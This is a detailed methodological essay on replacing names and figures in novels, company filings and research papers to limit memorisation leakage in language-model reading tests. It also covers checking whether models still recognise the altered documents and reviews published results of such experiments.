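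A paraphrase can lose details even if it agrees with the original on whether the news is good. If it replaces an agency's name with "the regulatory body", it no longer fully answers a question about which agency received a company's report. It can also turn "may" into "will" or drop a condition from a loan agreement without changing the general tone. In a reading test, someone would have to recheck every question after each round of paraphrasing. It would be safer to keep the passages that contain the answers unchanged and let the model paraphrase only the rest, though those passages may be the ones that identify the company.

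Length is another obstacle. Wu, Yang and colleagues excluded calls of more than 15,000 tokens because GPT-4o-mini could write at most 16,000 tokens at a time and would have cut off the end. Annual reports are often longer. A tester could neuter a report in parts, but would need to use the same replacement map for every part, so that "FIRM_3" is the same company in the accounts and in the chairman's letter. The independent model should then read the whole neutered report, because clues that are harmless separately might together identify the company.

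### Swapping names between companies

Greve and Sablica swapped names between different companies' earnings calls. They split the managers' presentations from 35 calls in early 2018 into 1,819 short passages and hid company names, web addresses and executives' names. They then grouped passages with similar meanings and swapped some of the remaining names of organisations and products between companies. For example, if one company says it won a contract with Xilinx and its rival says the same about iC-Haus, each passage names the other's customer after the swap and still reads naturally.

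They ran the procedure 30 times, and each time it ran out of suitable pairs after altering only about 4% of the passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right company for 93.4% of these passages before the exchange and 60.2% afterwards. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 88.8% to 56.4%. The starting figures were high even though the companies' own names were already hidden. The procedure selects passages that mention other organisations or products, and such passages are probably easier to identify than most.

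Swapping names sometimes led both models to mistake a company for its rival. They attributed a passage from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, to its competitor Synopsys, and vice versa. This mistake hides the real company, but a model might then use what it remembers about the wrong one. A similar problem arises when a tester swaps two characters' names within a novel.

Other swaps produced nonsense. IBM's consulting division, Global Business Services, became "Global Business King", after the games company King, and the altered call gave IBM a fast-growing "Candy Crush" business. Both models still recognised IBM. A tester who asked which business grew by 40% would have to change the answer to "Candy Crush" and check that nothing else in the call contradicts it. This makes the method poorly suited to reading tests, which need the whole document to be consistent.

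### Identifying a company from its accounts

Testers may not always have to change the figures. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could identify Japanese companies from their annual reports. The models saw the balance sheet, cash flow statement, profit and loss statement and summary figures, without company names or exact years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, naming the company 5% of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never named it.

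Sugiura and colleagues also checked whether models were better at detecting accounting fraud in older reports, which are more likely to be in the models' training data. They found no such pattern, but they don't claim that their test is free of contamination. A model might remember something about a set of accounts without being able to name the company.

The result may not hold for the best-known firms, since many Japanese listed companies get much less attention than Apple or Microsoft. Current models may also do better. Still, the result suggests that a tester who asks only about the tables of lesser-known companies could hide the names and keep the real figures. The narrative part of a report is riskier because it describes the company's history and business.

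Another option is to replace exact values with ranges. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) did this for a test in which models use a founder's education and career to predict whether a startup will succeed. They removed names, places and dates, replaced each university's name with its position in a world ranking, and grouped the lengths of jobs into ranges. They then asked models to identify 300 successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, identified 77.0% from the original profiles and 15.1% from the edited ones. For DeepSeek-R1, without web access, the figure fell from 17.2% to 1.3%.

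Removing the names of people and institutions produced almost all of the improvement. With only those names removed, the two models identified 18.3% and 1.2% of the founders. Replacing exact values with ranges therefore did little more to hide the founders, and in a reading test it would make it impossible to ask for those values. The gap between the two models is also a reason to turn off web search during the test, since a model that can look up the original document doesn't need to remember it.

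### The special problems of research papers

A language model can recognize a research paper from its title, authors, method and dataset names, citations and results. None of the finance researchers above tried their procedures on papers, although Greve and Sablica suggest using theirs on patents and medical transcripts. Papers are harder to alter than filings in some ways, because the names in them often describe what they refer to and their arguments depend on other published work.

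For example, a 2018 paper introduced BERT, the model that Ravichander and colleagues used to find hard-to-predict words. The name stands for "Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers", where "bidirectional" means that BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap to work out what is missing. If a tester renames the model "Tarvo" but keeps the full phrase, the initials no longer match, and the phrase still identifies the paper. Removing the phrase solves both problems, but the tester has to keep "bidirectional" wherever the paper uses it to explain the method.

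General technical terms should usually stay. A Transformer, for example, is a widely used design for language models, and the paper refers readers elsewhere for a full description. If the tester replaced "Transformer" with an invented word, even an expert couldn't tell how the model was built. The names of rival models and datasets are easier to replace, but their descriptions can identify them. A reader could recognise SQuAD from its description as a collection of 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages, even if the tester changed its name.

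Suppose the tester renames BERT "Tarvo", its rival OpenAI GPT "Ludden" and SQuAD "Dataset B", and also removes the title, authors and citations. Here is what happens to six possible questions:

| Question about the original paper | Original answer | Answer after replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the paper's models scores highest on SQuAD 1.1? | BERT | Tarvo | The remembered name is wrong, but a model can guess that the paper's own method won |
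| Which rival reads only from left to right? | OpenAI GPT | Ludden | The remembered name is wrong |
| What F1 score does BERT reach on SQuAD 1.1? | 93.2 | 93.2 | Memory still helps if the model recognises the paper |
| What share of tokens does BERT's training select for prediction? | 15% | 15% | Memory still helps if the model recognises the method |
| Why does the training hide words? | Otherwise, a model that reads in both directions could see the word it has to predict | The same | A model that knows the field can answer without the paper |
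| What does "BERT" stand for? | Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers | None | The tester has to drop the question |

Only the question about the rival becomes clearly harder to answer from memory. Most useful questions about a paper concern its results, methods and reasoning, and replacing names does little to stop a model from answering those from memory.

Changing the results in a research paper is riskier than rescaling a company's accounts. Multiplying an F1 score of 93.2 by 1.3 gives 121, but the maximum is 100. Subtracting the same amount from every score would preserve the ranking and the gaps between models, but the tester would have to change every related number in the text and charts and check whether the conclusions still follow. Names also appear inside diagrams, where a program that edits only text won't find them.

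The table below gives a starting point for each kind of document.

| Document | Replace | Keep | Rescale or shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Characters' names and nicknames, title, author, and places where the plot allows it | Plot, family relationships, and places that the plot depends on | Usually nothing |
| Annual report | Company, stock symbol, subsidiaries, products, executives and web addresses | Industry, accounting terms, percentages and the order of events | All amounts of money by the same factor, and all dates by the same interval |
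| Earnings call | As for an annual report, plus the names of analysts and company events | Each speaker's role, and the exact wording of passages that contain answers | As for an annual report, with weekdays that match the new dates |
| Research paper | Title, authors, citations, and the names of new methods, rivals and datasets | Technical terms, descriptions of methods and the design of experiments | Usually nothing, because changed results may no longer support the conclusions |

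## Checking whether the model still recognises the document

Changing the names in *Mrs Dalloway* leaves most of what makes the book recognisable. If Clarissa Dalloway becomes Harriet Pemberton, she still goes out for flowers on a June morning, an aeroplane still writes an advertisement in smoke, and a shell-shocked veteran still throws himself from a window a few hours before her party. The sentences are still Woolf's. Similarly, an altered company filing still describes the year's real events, often with the real figures. The tester therefore has to check for re-identification, that is, whether the model can work out what the document is despite the new names.

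A description can identify someone as precisely as a name. "The novelist who founded the Hogarth Press with her husband" fits only Virginia Woolf. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to keep models from learning facts about particular people and places by anonymising their training text. The researchers report that their program missed 10–13% of the names and warn that some descriptions it left in place fit only one entity.

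A model can also recognise a text by its style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked recent models who had written stories published in September and October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model with a knowledge cutoff in June, identified the author of each of the 15 stories by the most widely read writers. One was Joyce Carol Oates's "Lost Child", which it recognised by its subject and its clipped sentences. Paraphrasing the stories to hide their style didn't help much with familiar authors. Of 34 stories by writers whom another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated as very familiar, Fable 5.2 named the author of 32 before paraphrasing and 27.5 on average afterwards.

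These stories were too new to be in the training data, so a model's naming the author doesn't prove that it has seen the story before. Fable 5.2 could recognise Oates's style, but it could not have memorised the plot of "Lost Child". For a reading test, whether the model can name the title matters more than whether it can name the author.

### Running the check

The tester gives the model the altered text, with web search turned off, and asks for the title and author, or for the company and the year. As in a closed-book run, the prompt should require an answer, and it should also ask how confident the model is. On recent texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%.

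Asking the model only once can miss a document it recognises. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 five times who had written each of a set of Reddit comments, it was right every time for 25% of them, wrong every time for 63%, and right only sometimes for the other 12%. Accuracy can also depend on how much the model reasons. For 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. The check should therefore allow at least as much reasoning as the reading test does.

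The tester then repeats the check on the same documents with their original names, and on altered documents from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Suppose a model identifies 36 of 40 novels in their original form, 14 of those 36 after replacement, and none of 20 new novels. The replacement has hidden 22 of the 36. The model's failure to identify any new novels suggests that the other 14 aren't lucky guesses. If it did give the correct title for a new novel, the tester had probably left the title somewhere in the text.

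A model can often recognise a company from a filing it has never seen, because it knows the business from older sources. New filings therefore serve as a comparison in a test on companies. If the model names the company for 70% of old filings and 60% of new ones, most of its success on the old filings probably comes from knowing the companies rather than from having seen the filings. It may then know what a company sells but not the figures that the questions ask for.

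Someone should read the answers as well as count them. *ANIMASK* (2026), a test of role play in fictional worlds, used a recognition check to choose stories that six models didn't already know. The researchers showed each model the first 300 words and asked it to identify the work. They also ran four other checks for memory, including name cloze, and reviewed every suspicious result by hand. None showed memory of a story; they were caused by easily guessed names, scene headings that all such scripts share, and technical faults that disappeared on a second run.

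Showing the model three hundred words is a quick first check, but a model that doesn't recognise the book from them may still recognise it from a later chapter. The final check should use the whole altered document, since the model will have all of it in its prompt during the test.

### Recognising novels from short passages

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements for fiction. The researchers showed models passages from 20 well-known English-language novels and asked for the title and author, counting an answer as correct only if both were right. The passages were in ten languages: the original English, published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and new machine translations into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which the researchers found no published version.

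Half the passages contained exactly one character's name, and the researchers tested these both with the name in place and with it masked. The other half contained no character names. The table gives the share of passages that the models identified, first averaged over all the models and then for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Text | All models, name intact | All models, name masked | Llama 3.1 70B, name intact | Llama 3.1 70B, name masked | Llama 3.1 70B, no name to begin with |
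|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 63.8% | 33.6% | 76.2% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Published translations | 47.2% | 13.3% | 47.1% | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| New machine translations | 36.5% | 6.7% | 46.2% | 8.4% | 9.2% |

Masking a single name cut recognition by almost half in English, by 72% in the published translations and by 82% in the new ones. These are large effects, although the conclusion of *OWL* calls the effect of masking modest. Llama did about as well on passages that never had a name as on masked ones, so the loss seems to come from the missing name and not from disruption by the mask.

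The models still identified a third of the English passages without the character's name. The masking covered only characters, so a place name may have helped in some cases, and the wording was probably enough in others.

GPT-4o did best, identifying 92.3% of the English passages, 83.4% of the published translations and 69.4% of the new ones. It can't have memorised the wording of the new translations, which didn't exist when it was trained, but these passages kept their names, and a name like "Huckleberry" or "Hermione" identifies a book in almost any language. The 69.4% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o can recognise a story from its content alone. With names masked in the new translations, models averaged 6.7%, which suggests that they find this hard when they have only a few lines to go on.

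Shuffling the words lowered recognition by about 6 to 7 points in the published translations and 3 to 8 points in the new ones, much less than masking the name did. The models seem to depend more on which words occur than on their order, so rearranging sentences would do little to disguise a book, though replacing its unusual words might do more.

Luck explains very little of this overall. On passages from nine books published in 2024, the models named the right book 0.1% of the time with the names intact and never with them masked. But a tester should allow for default guesses of the most famous titles. The models wrongly answered *Pride and Prejudice* 535 times for masked English passages from other books, so some of their correct answers for that novel, which is one of the 20, were probably default guesses too. They also wrongly answered *Things Fall Apart*, which is set in Nigeria, 2,969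 times for masked passages in Yoruba, a Nigerian language.

The scoring can also miss useful recognition. A common error was naming the wrong *Harry Potter* book, which counts as a failure even though a model that recognises the series can still draw on a great deal of information about the characters.

### From a passage to a whole novel

The English passages with names averaged 65 tokens, or about 50 words. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 1,500 passages of that length, and a model may need to recognise only one of them to identify the book. If it had a one-in-three chance of recognising each passage, independently of the others, it would fail on ten in a row less than 2% of the time.

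The chances aren't independent, because a model that hasn't learned a book will fail on nearly all its passages. On passages with no names, the highest score by any model was 100% for *Alice in Wonderland* but only 25% for *Paper Towns*, a 2008 novel by John Green. The average of 33.6% thus combines books that models recognise from almost any page with books they rarely recognise.

A model will probably recognise a famous novel much more often from the whole book than from a passage. Srivastava and colleagues found that models identified English passages of more than 100 tokens about 18 points more often than those under 50. Desai and colleagues tested longer texts and found that Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A model given the whole novel can also recognise the plot, which a 50-word passage can't show.

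Entity replacement could hide a book better or worse than the masks in *OWL*. It covers places and titles as well as characters, and a name like Pemberton may lead a model to guess the wrong book. But it also keeps sentences whole, where a mask leaves a visible gap, and that may make the rest of the text easier to recognise. The models in *OWL* are also about two years old, and newer ones can probably recognise more books. Testers therefore have to measure the recognition rate themselves instead of taking it from *OWL*.

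### Recognising companies and research papers

Companies have been hard to anonymise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied entity neutering to chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year. It named the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of calls from each of the seven largest American technology firms. It also gave the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls.

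These are among the most discussed companies in the world, but GPT-4o also recognised a call from Ethan Allen, a much smaller furniture company. The altered text replaced numbers and places with labels such as "number_e" and "location_x", but still mentioned a retail division, design centres, a change in the tax laws, and a large order that the customer had asked the company to hold back. GPT-4o correctly named both the company and the quarter, the first of 2018. In the tests Mullins described, models did no better than chance at identifying companies from neutered news articles. Executives' statements usually contain more detail than articles, which may explain much of the difference.

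Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, used whole transcripts, typically of more than 8,000 words, from a wider range of companies. They masked the names of companies and people in 327 calls and asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, which company each call came from. It gave the exact stock symbol for 66% of the calls, and none of those transcripts still contained the symbol. A version of the model a third of the size did worse.

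Under a looser rule that also accepted the first word of the company's name, the larger model correctly identified the company in 75% of the calls. The researchers then removed every capitalised word, number and year, and the model still identified 63%. Even this hid only a few more of the companies, and few testers would remove so much, since the remaining text would be useless for most questions about a filing.

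In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, dates and share prices from 400 summaries of company news from July to September 2025. They kept figures such as revenue because these were the news being reported. For each summary, models had to pick the company it described from four of similar size in the same industry. Commercial models picked the right one in 62% to 74% of cases, while Laya, an open model, did so in 32%.

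Some companies are in the news more than others, so a guess based on coverage alone would score above the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers chose wrong options with similar amounts of coverage, which lowered that score to 28%, from 36% with randomly chosen options. The correction for lucky guesses therefore uses 28% as the chance level instead of 25%. By that estimate, the commercial models knew the company in about 47% to 64% of cases, and Laya did in about 6%.

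A model can also choose the right company by elimination. If the news mentions the number of stores and only one of the four companies runs stores, the model doesn't need to remember the news. Naming a company without a list, as Qwen3.5-27B did, is stronger evidence of recognition. The gap between Laya and the commercial models also suggests that one model is not a reliable check of whether a text is safe for another.

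No comparable figures exist for research papers with the names in them replaced, but Desai and colleagues' results on new papers give a rough idea of the problem. Opus 5.5 named at least one author of 61% of the papers that cited their authors' own work and 30% of those that didn't. Removing citations would probably make authors harder to identify, but the model would still recognise many from the subject and the writing. As with the stories, the papers were too new for Opus 5.5 to have memorised their results.

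### Recognising the document and remembering the answer

A model that recognises a document may still be unable to answer a question about it from memory. With an altered novel, it has to recognise the book and then recall the relevant detail. If the answer is a character's name, it also has to work out which new name replaced the original.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the altered novels in a test, remembers the answers to 40% of the questions about them, and finds the right new name half the time. It can then answer 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16% of the questions about names from memory. If it would find 58% of the answers by reading, memory adds 16% of the remaining 42%, or about 7 points, to its score. When the answer isn't a name, as with Clarissa's dress, the model doesn't need to find a new one, and the gain is about 13 points. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason for concern,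 but it doesn't measure how much the score is inflated.

Dehkordi and colleagues tested whether recognition helped their models predict share prices. They measured the rank correlation between a model's forecasts for different shares and how those shares moved, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. For the model that recognised the most companies, restoring the masked identities barely changed the correlation, from 0.026 to 0.029 on 5,923 cases.

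This could mean that knowing the company doesn't help, or that the model used the same memories in both versions, since it could identify many of the companies even when their names were hidden. The researchers say that the comparison isn't a test of memorisation. They have registered a plan for a better one, using news published after all the models came out, but had not run it as of November 2026. Both tests also concern prediction rather than reading.

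Efe and colleagues tested how well their model did without the document. It had to predict whether a company would later correct accounts it had already published. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a call that preceded such a correction than to a similar call from another company, so guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.665 with the whole masked transcript and 0.651 with only the company's name and the date of the call. What it knew about the company was therefore nearly as useful as the 8,000-word transcript, although this doesn't prove that it used that knowledge when it had the transcript.

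They also compared calls that the model recognised with calls that it didn't. It scored 0.69 where it recognised the company that made the correction and at least one of the others, and 0.73 where that company and at least one of the others went unrecognised. These scores give no sign that recognition helped, but the second rests on only 13 groups of calls, and its true value could plausibly be from 0.50 to 0.92.

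Failure to recognise a document is also weak evidence. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the masking has failed if the model names the company, but may also have failed if it doesn't. A model may complete a half-remembered sentence correctly without knowing which book it comes from.

Telling the model to ignore what it remembers does not solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 when forecasting whether American economic growth would be above 2.5%. It was right 98.0% of the time for the years after 2010 that its training data covered, but 40% of the time for the period after its training data ended.

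### Testing whether recognition helps

A more direct test checks whether the model can translate a remembered answer into the new names. In the altered *Mrs Dalloway*, Peter Walsh has become Martin Hale and Clarissa has become Harriet. The tester removes Hale's visit to Harriet, and every later mention of it, then asks who came to see her while she was sewing. The rest of the novel stays in the prompt, so the model can still work out that Hale is the old suitor back from India.

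If the model answers "Martin Hale", it may have recognised the book, remembered Walsh and matched him to his new name. If it answers "Peter Walsh", it remembered the scene but didn't substitute the new name. "Martin Hale" could also be a sensible guess from the rest of the story, so the tester should put the same question to people who haven't read Woolf, or to a model that wasn't trained on the book. Only the margin by which the tested model outscores them is evidence of memory.

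The tester can also ask the model separately for the name of the book, the visitor in the original and the visitor's name in the altered version. This shows what the model can do when asked, but the version with the missing scene is better evidence of what it does during an ordinary test, where nobody mentions the original.

With enough documents, the tester can look for the effect in the scores themselves. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* does this for finance. It examines whether a model's forecasts track the real outcomes more closely when the model is more likely to have memorised the text. For a reading test, the tester can divide the questions by whether the model answered them in a closed-book run with the original names, and divide the documents by whether the model recognised them after replacement. The results might look like this:

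| Questions | Accuracy on recognised documents | Accuracy on unrecognised documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered closed-book | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Not answered closed-book | 65% | 60% | 5 points |

Recognised documents may be easier to read, which could explain the 5-point difference on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory. The difference is 15 points on questions that it could answer from memory, and the extra 10 points suggest that recognising a document lets the model use answers it already knew. If the two differences were equal, the model might recognise many of the documents without gaining anything from it. The comparison needs dozens of documents in each group, because a few unusually easy or difficult books could produce a 10-point difference by themselves.

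## What happened to scores when names were replaced

Changing the names in a document usually lowers a model's score, even if the model can still recognise the document. Two groups measured this on long texts in 2024. The models they tested are now obsolete, but most later experiments use short passages and so can't replace these results.

### Scores without the document

In *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) made prompts of 16,000 to 256,000 words by adding unrelated documents to those that answered a question. One of their sets has 124 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two tests in which a model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. For example, to say when a film's director died, the model has to find the director's name in one article and the date of death in another.

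Annotators chose the replacements by hand and changed other words as well as names. Yuan and colleagues told them to change as many words as possible, to avoid replacing a word with its synonym, and to start with words that have no synonyms, since it is hard to catch every synonym in a long text. The annotators then read the altered text and revised any replacement that caused a contradiction. The new text could conflict with common knowledge as long as a reader could still find the answer in it, so some of the changes amount to counterfactual rewriting. Two people made about 700 replacements in the English sets in two days.

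Three small models then answered the 124 questions without any documents. Yi-6B scored 16.11 out of 100 with the original wording and 6.06 with the altered wording. ChatGLM3-6B fell from 12.24 to 4.96. Llama 2 7B, which could answer few of the questions even with the original wording, fell from 3.52 to 2.43. Yuan and colleagues scored the answers with a form of F1, not by the percentage correct. It ignores common words and gives no credit unless the answer contains enough of the keywords annotators had marked.

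Yi and ChatGLM3 lost about 60% of their closed-book scores when names were replaced. Some fall was inevitable, because a model that gives the original answer is wrong once the answer has changed, but the size of the fall is informative. The remaining scores may come from partial credit, guesses and answers that the annotators left unchanged. The test used one small set of questions and three weak models, so we can infer little about current models from the exact figures.

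*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* tests stronger models with a method called SeedRG. GPT-4o-mini replaced each entity in a question, its answer and the supporting passages with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as one composer for another. As an added filter, the program generated new names if a model answered the altered question correctly in any of three runs without the passages. The researchers applied SeedRG to HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and QASC, a multiple-choice science test. The table gives accuracy before and after replacement.

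| Test | Model | Closed-book | Reduction in closed-book score | With supporting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 50.0% → 1.4% | 97% | 83.8% → 43.2% |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% → 13.5% | 71% | 93.2% → 73.0% |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% → 4.1% | 87% | 81.1% → 51.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5 | 62.9% → 11.4% | 82% | 82.9% → 57.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% → 12.9% | 67% | 92.9% → 78.6% |
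| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% → 5.7% | 86% | 81.4% → 57.1% |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 75.0% → 14.0% | 81% | 93.0% → 85.0% |
| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% → 17.0% | 79% | 99.0% → 86.0% |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% → 16.0% | 79% | 98.0% → 92.0% |

GPT-5 answered half of the 74 HotpotQA questions closed-book with the original names, but only one with the new names. The researchers say that SeedRG reduces leakage by at least 78%. That holds for the average closed-book score of the three models, which fell by 85% on HotpotQA, 79% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 80% on QASC, but not for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by only 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

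One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini produced the altered questions. If it also did the filtering, it would have let through questions that only a stronger model could answer. On QASC, the models scored 14% to 17% after replacement, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options, so there was little above-chance accuracy left to remove.

### Scores with the document

SeedRG's effect on accuracy when the model has the passages is harder to explain. The main results include only leakage error and answerability, but the two add up to this accuracy. For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, it fell from 0.838 (0.500 + 0.338) before replacement to 0.432 (0.014 + 0.418) afterwards. That is a drop from 62 correct answers to 32, even though GPT-5 had the supporting passages both times.

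The researchers say that their method preserves the difficulty of the questions, but the loss of memorized answers alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 41 points. Suppose that GPT-5, when given the original passages, correctly answered all 37 questions it had answered correctly closed-book. Then it must have answered 25 of the other 37 by reading. If it could still answer those 25 after the names were replaced, it answered only 7 of the 37 it used to know. It would be strange if the questions GPT-5 knew were so much harder to answer from the text than the ones it didn't. Some of the altered questions were probably harder than the originals, or no longer had a clear answer.

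The claim about difficulty rests on a comparison of graphs. A program draws each question and its passages as a graph, with entities as points and the relations between them as lines, and rejects the question if the graph changes after replacement. To test whether the graph matters, the researchers had passages rewritten from altered graphs. Scores stayed about the same when the rewritten passages kept the relations, and fell when the relations were rearranged. This shows that rearranging relations makes questions harder, but not that the altered questions are as easy as the originals, because all the passages in this comparison had new names. Replacement can also make a sentence awkward or leave a nickname that no longer matches the name, without changing the graph.

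Replacement was still useful for SeedRG's main purpose, comparing retrieval systems, which search a collection for relevant passages and put them in a model's prompt. With GPT-5, four such systems scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original HotpotQA questions, so they looked nearly equal. On the altered questions, they scored between 29.7% and 47.3%. Harder questions can also separate systems, so the wider gap isn't entirely due to less leakage. Each test used only 70 to 100 questions, and the contexts were a few short passages, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a book.

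Scores fell less with the replacements that Yuan and colleagues made by hand. With 16,000 words of documents and without the misleading facts they added in other runs, Yi-6B's score fell from 30.71 to 23.84 and ChatGLM3-6B's from 28.48 to 21.32. Being unable to answer from memory could account for these falls of about 7 points, since the same models' scores had fallen by 10 and 7 points when they answered without the documents.

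The models handled the documents so poorly that it is hard to be more precise. With 64,000 words of documents and the original wording, Yi scored 10.43, below the 16.11 it got without documents. The documents seem to have kept it from giving answers it could produce without them.

Results on two other sets are mixed. Before replacing anything, Yuan and colleagues removed questions from both sets that people could answer from common knowledge. At 16,000 words, ChatGLM3's score fell from 41.46 to 33.54 on the English set but barely changed on the Chinese set, from 44.80 to 44.90. They treat falls on these sets as evidence of leakage. Leakage may explain the English result, but the altered passages could also have been harder to read.

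Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, controlled the replacement more closely. They took the introductions of 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles, on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text with all the names, numbers and dates replaced. They searched the web to make sure the invented names didn't belong to anyone, and wrote rules to keep each text consistent. For example, if nine injured and five dead make fourteen casualties in the original, the new numbers must also add up.

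All nine models tested did worse on the altered texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, fell from 80.92% to 75.61%. The 15.7% drop reported in the paper's abstract is the largest for any one model on any one type of question. A small fall can still matter for a model that makes few mistakes. Claude's error rate, for example, rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

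Scores fell most clearly on questions whose answers changed when names were replaced. On those that required reasoning, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Where the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models showed a clear loss. One would expect this if memory helps, since a remembered answer is still correct if replacement doesn't change it. Questions with unchanged answers may also be easier to guess.

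Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only the names or only the numbers and dates, again on questions whose answers stayed the same. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed and 1.7 points when only the names changed, though the smaller loss could be due to chance. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost more from new names (3.8 points) than from new numbers and dates (0.6 points). Changing only the names in a company filing may therefore leave cues that some models can use.

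This level of control takes a lot of human work. An AI system drafted the questions and rules, and people then spent about 200 hours checking and correcting them, or two hours per text of roughly 2,000 to 3,000 characters. At that rate, a 500,000-character novel would take several hundred hours.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) used newly written documents instead of editing existing ones. A language model wrote about 6,000 linked pages with invented names, based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. A program then replaced the invented names with the real ones to make a second set with the same sentences. Neither set should therefore have the leftover names and broken references that careless replacement causes.

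When models answered without the pages, they scored higher with the real names than with the replacements. Giving them the pages narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The pages were new in both versions, so the models can't have memorised their wording. The advantage must come from what they had already learned about the people and places.

Replacing names with placeholders can lower scores much more than replacing them with invented names. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names with numbered labels, such as "LOC-1" for London, to protect private information. They tested five older models on eleven tests, and put the original names back into the answers before scoring them. On three tests of science, common sense and following instructions, scores usually fell by less than 5 points. On RGB, where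 a model has to answer from supplied passages, they fell by 22 to 47 points.

A fall that large on a reading test suggests that the labels removed or confused information the models needed, although some of it could have happened because the models could no longer use what they had memorised. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised made no clear difference. The RGB prompts averaged only about 900 tokens, so the result is only a reason for caution about longer documents.

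### Novels, mysteries and television scenes

The other experiment from 2024 used whole novels. Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *XL²Bench*, had GPT-4-Turbo list the names, places and times in each chapter or section and propose substitutes, which they applied to the whole book and its questions. They tested one model, InternLM2-Chat-20B, though the caption to their results mentions six. They also tried keeping the original names and inserting an unrelated short story as an extra chapter. The table shows some of the scores, which match those for their Chinese novels.

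| Task | Original novels | Names, places and times replaced | Unrelated story inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 9.82 | 6.48 | 3.39 |
| Summarising a chapter | 17.22 | 5.11 | 5.23 |
| Summarising the novel | 17.29 | 4.96 | 13.41 |
| Describing a character | 21.98 | 3.33 | 2.49 |
| Answering in the role of a character | 11.65 | 12.12 | 13.79 |
| Counting the chapters | 53.33 | 53.33 | 53.33 |

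Only the last row gives the percentage of correct answers. For the others, Ni and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference text. Like F1, both can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

At first sight, the pattern fits leakage. The score for counting chapters, which doesn't require names, didn't change. Scores for summaries and character descriptions, which resemble the contents of a study guide, fell by more than half. Memory could also have helped considerably, because the novels averaged about 570,000 characters and Ni and colleagues cut the middle out of any that exceeded the model's limit of 200,000 tokens. If the missing part included the chapter in question, the model could summarise it only from memory.

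The version with the inserted story makes this explanation doubtful. It left every name in place, so the model could still use whatever it remembered, yet scores for chapter summaries and character descriptions fell about as far as they did after replacement, and scores for answering questions fell further. Ni and colleagues added questions about the inserted story to this version, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that scores on these tasks can drop sharply for reasons other than the loss of familiar names.

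The score of 3.33 for character descriptions is also suspiciously low. YaRN-Mistral-7B, a small model whose output Ni and colleagues describe as disorganised and often incoherent, got 8.35 on the same task with the original names. Perhaps the name in the question no longer matched the one in the book. GPT-4-Turbo worked through each novel in parts, so it could have given the same character different names. Ni and colleagues describe human checks of the generated questions and answers, but not of the substitute names.

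The test also used only novels that the model could have seen in training. If replacing the names in a novel it had never seen had lowered scores by the same amount, the fall would have had nothing to do with memory. Without that comparison, the results don't show why the altered novels were harder for this model.

*WHODUNIT*, which tests whether models can name the culprit of a mystery, shows that the choice of new names affects scores. Gupta tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini on stories from Project Gutenberg, asking for each culprit ten times and taking the most common answer. He found most of the correct answers on study-guide sites such as CliffsNotes, so many of them were probably in the models' training data. Overall, GPT-4-turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o-mini 74.1%.

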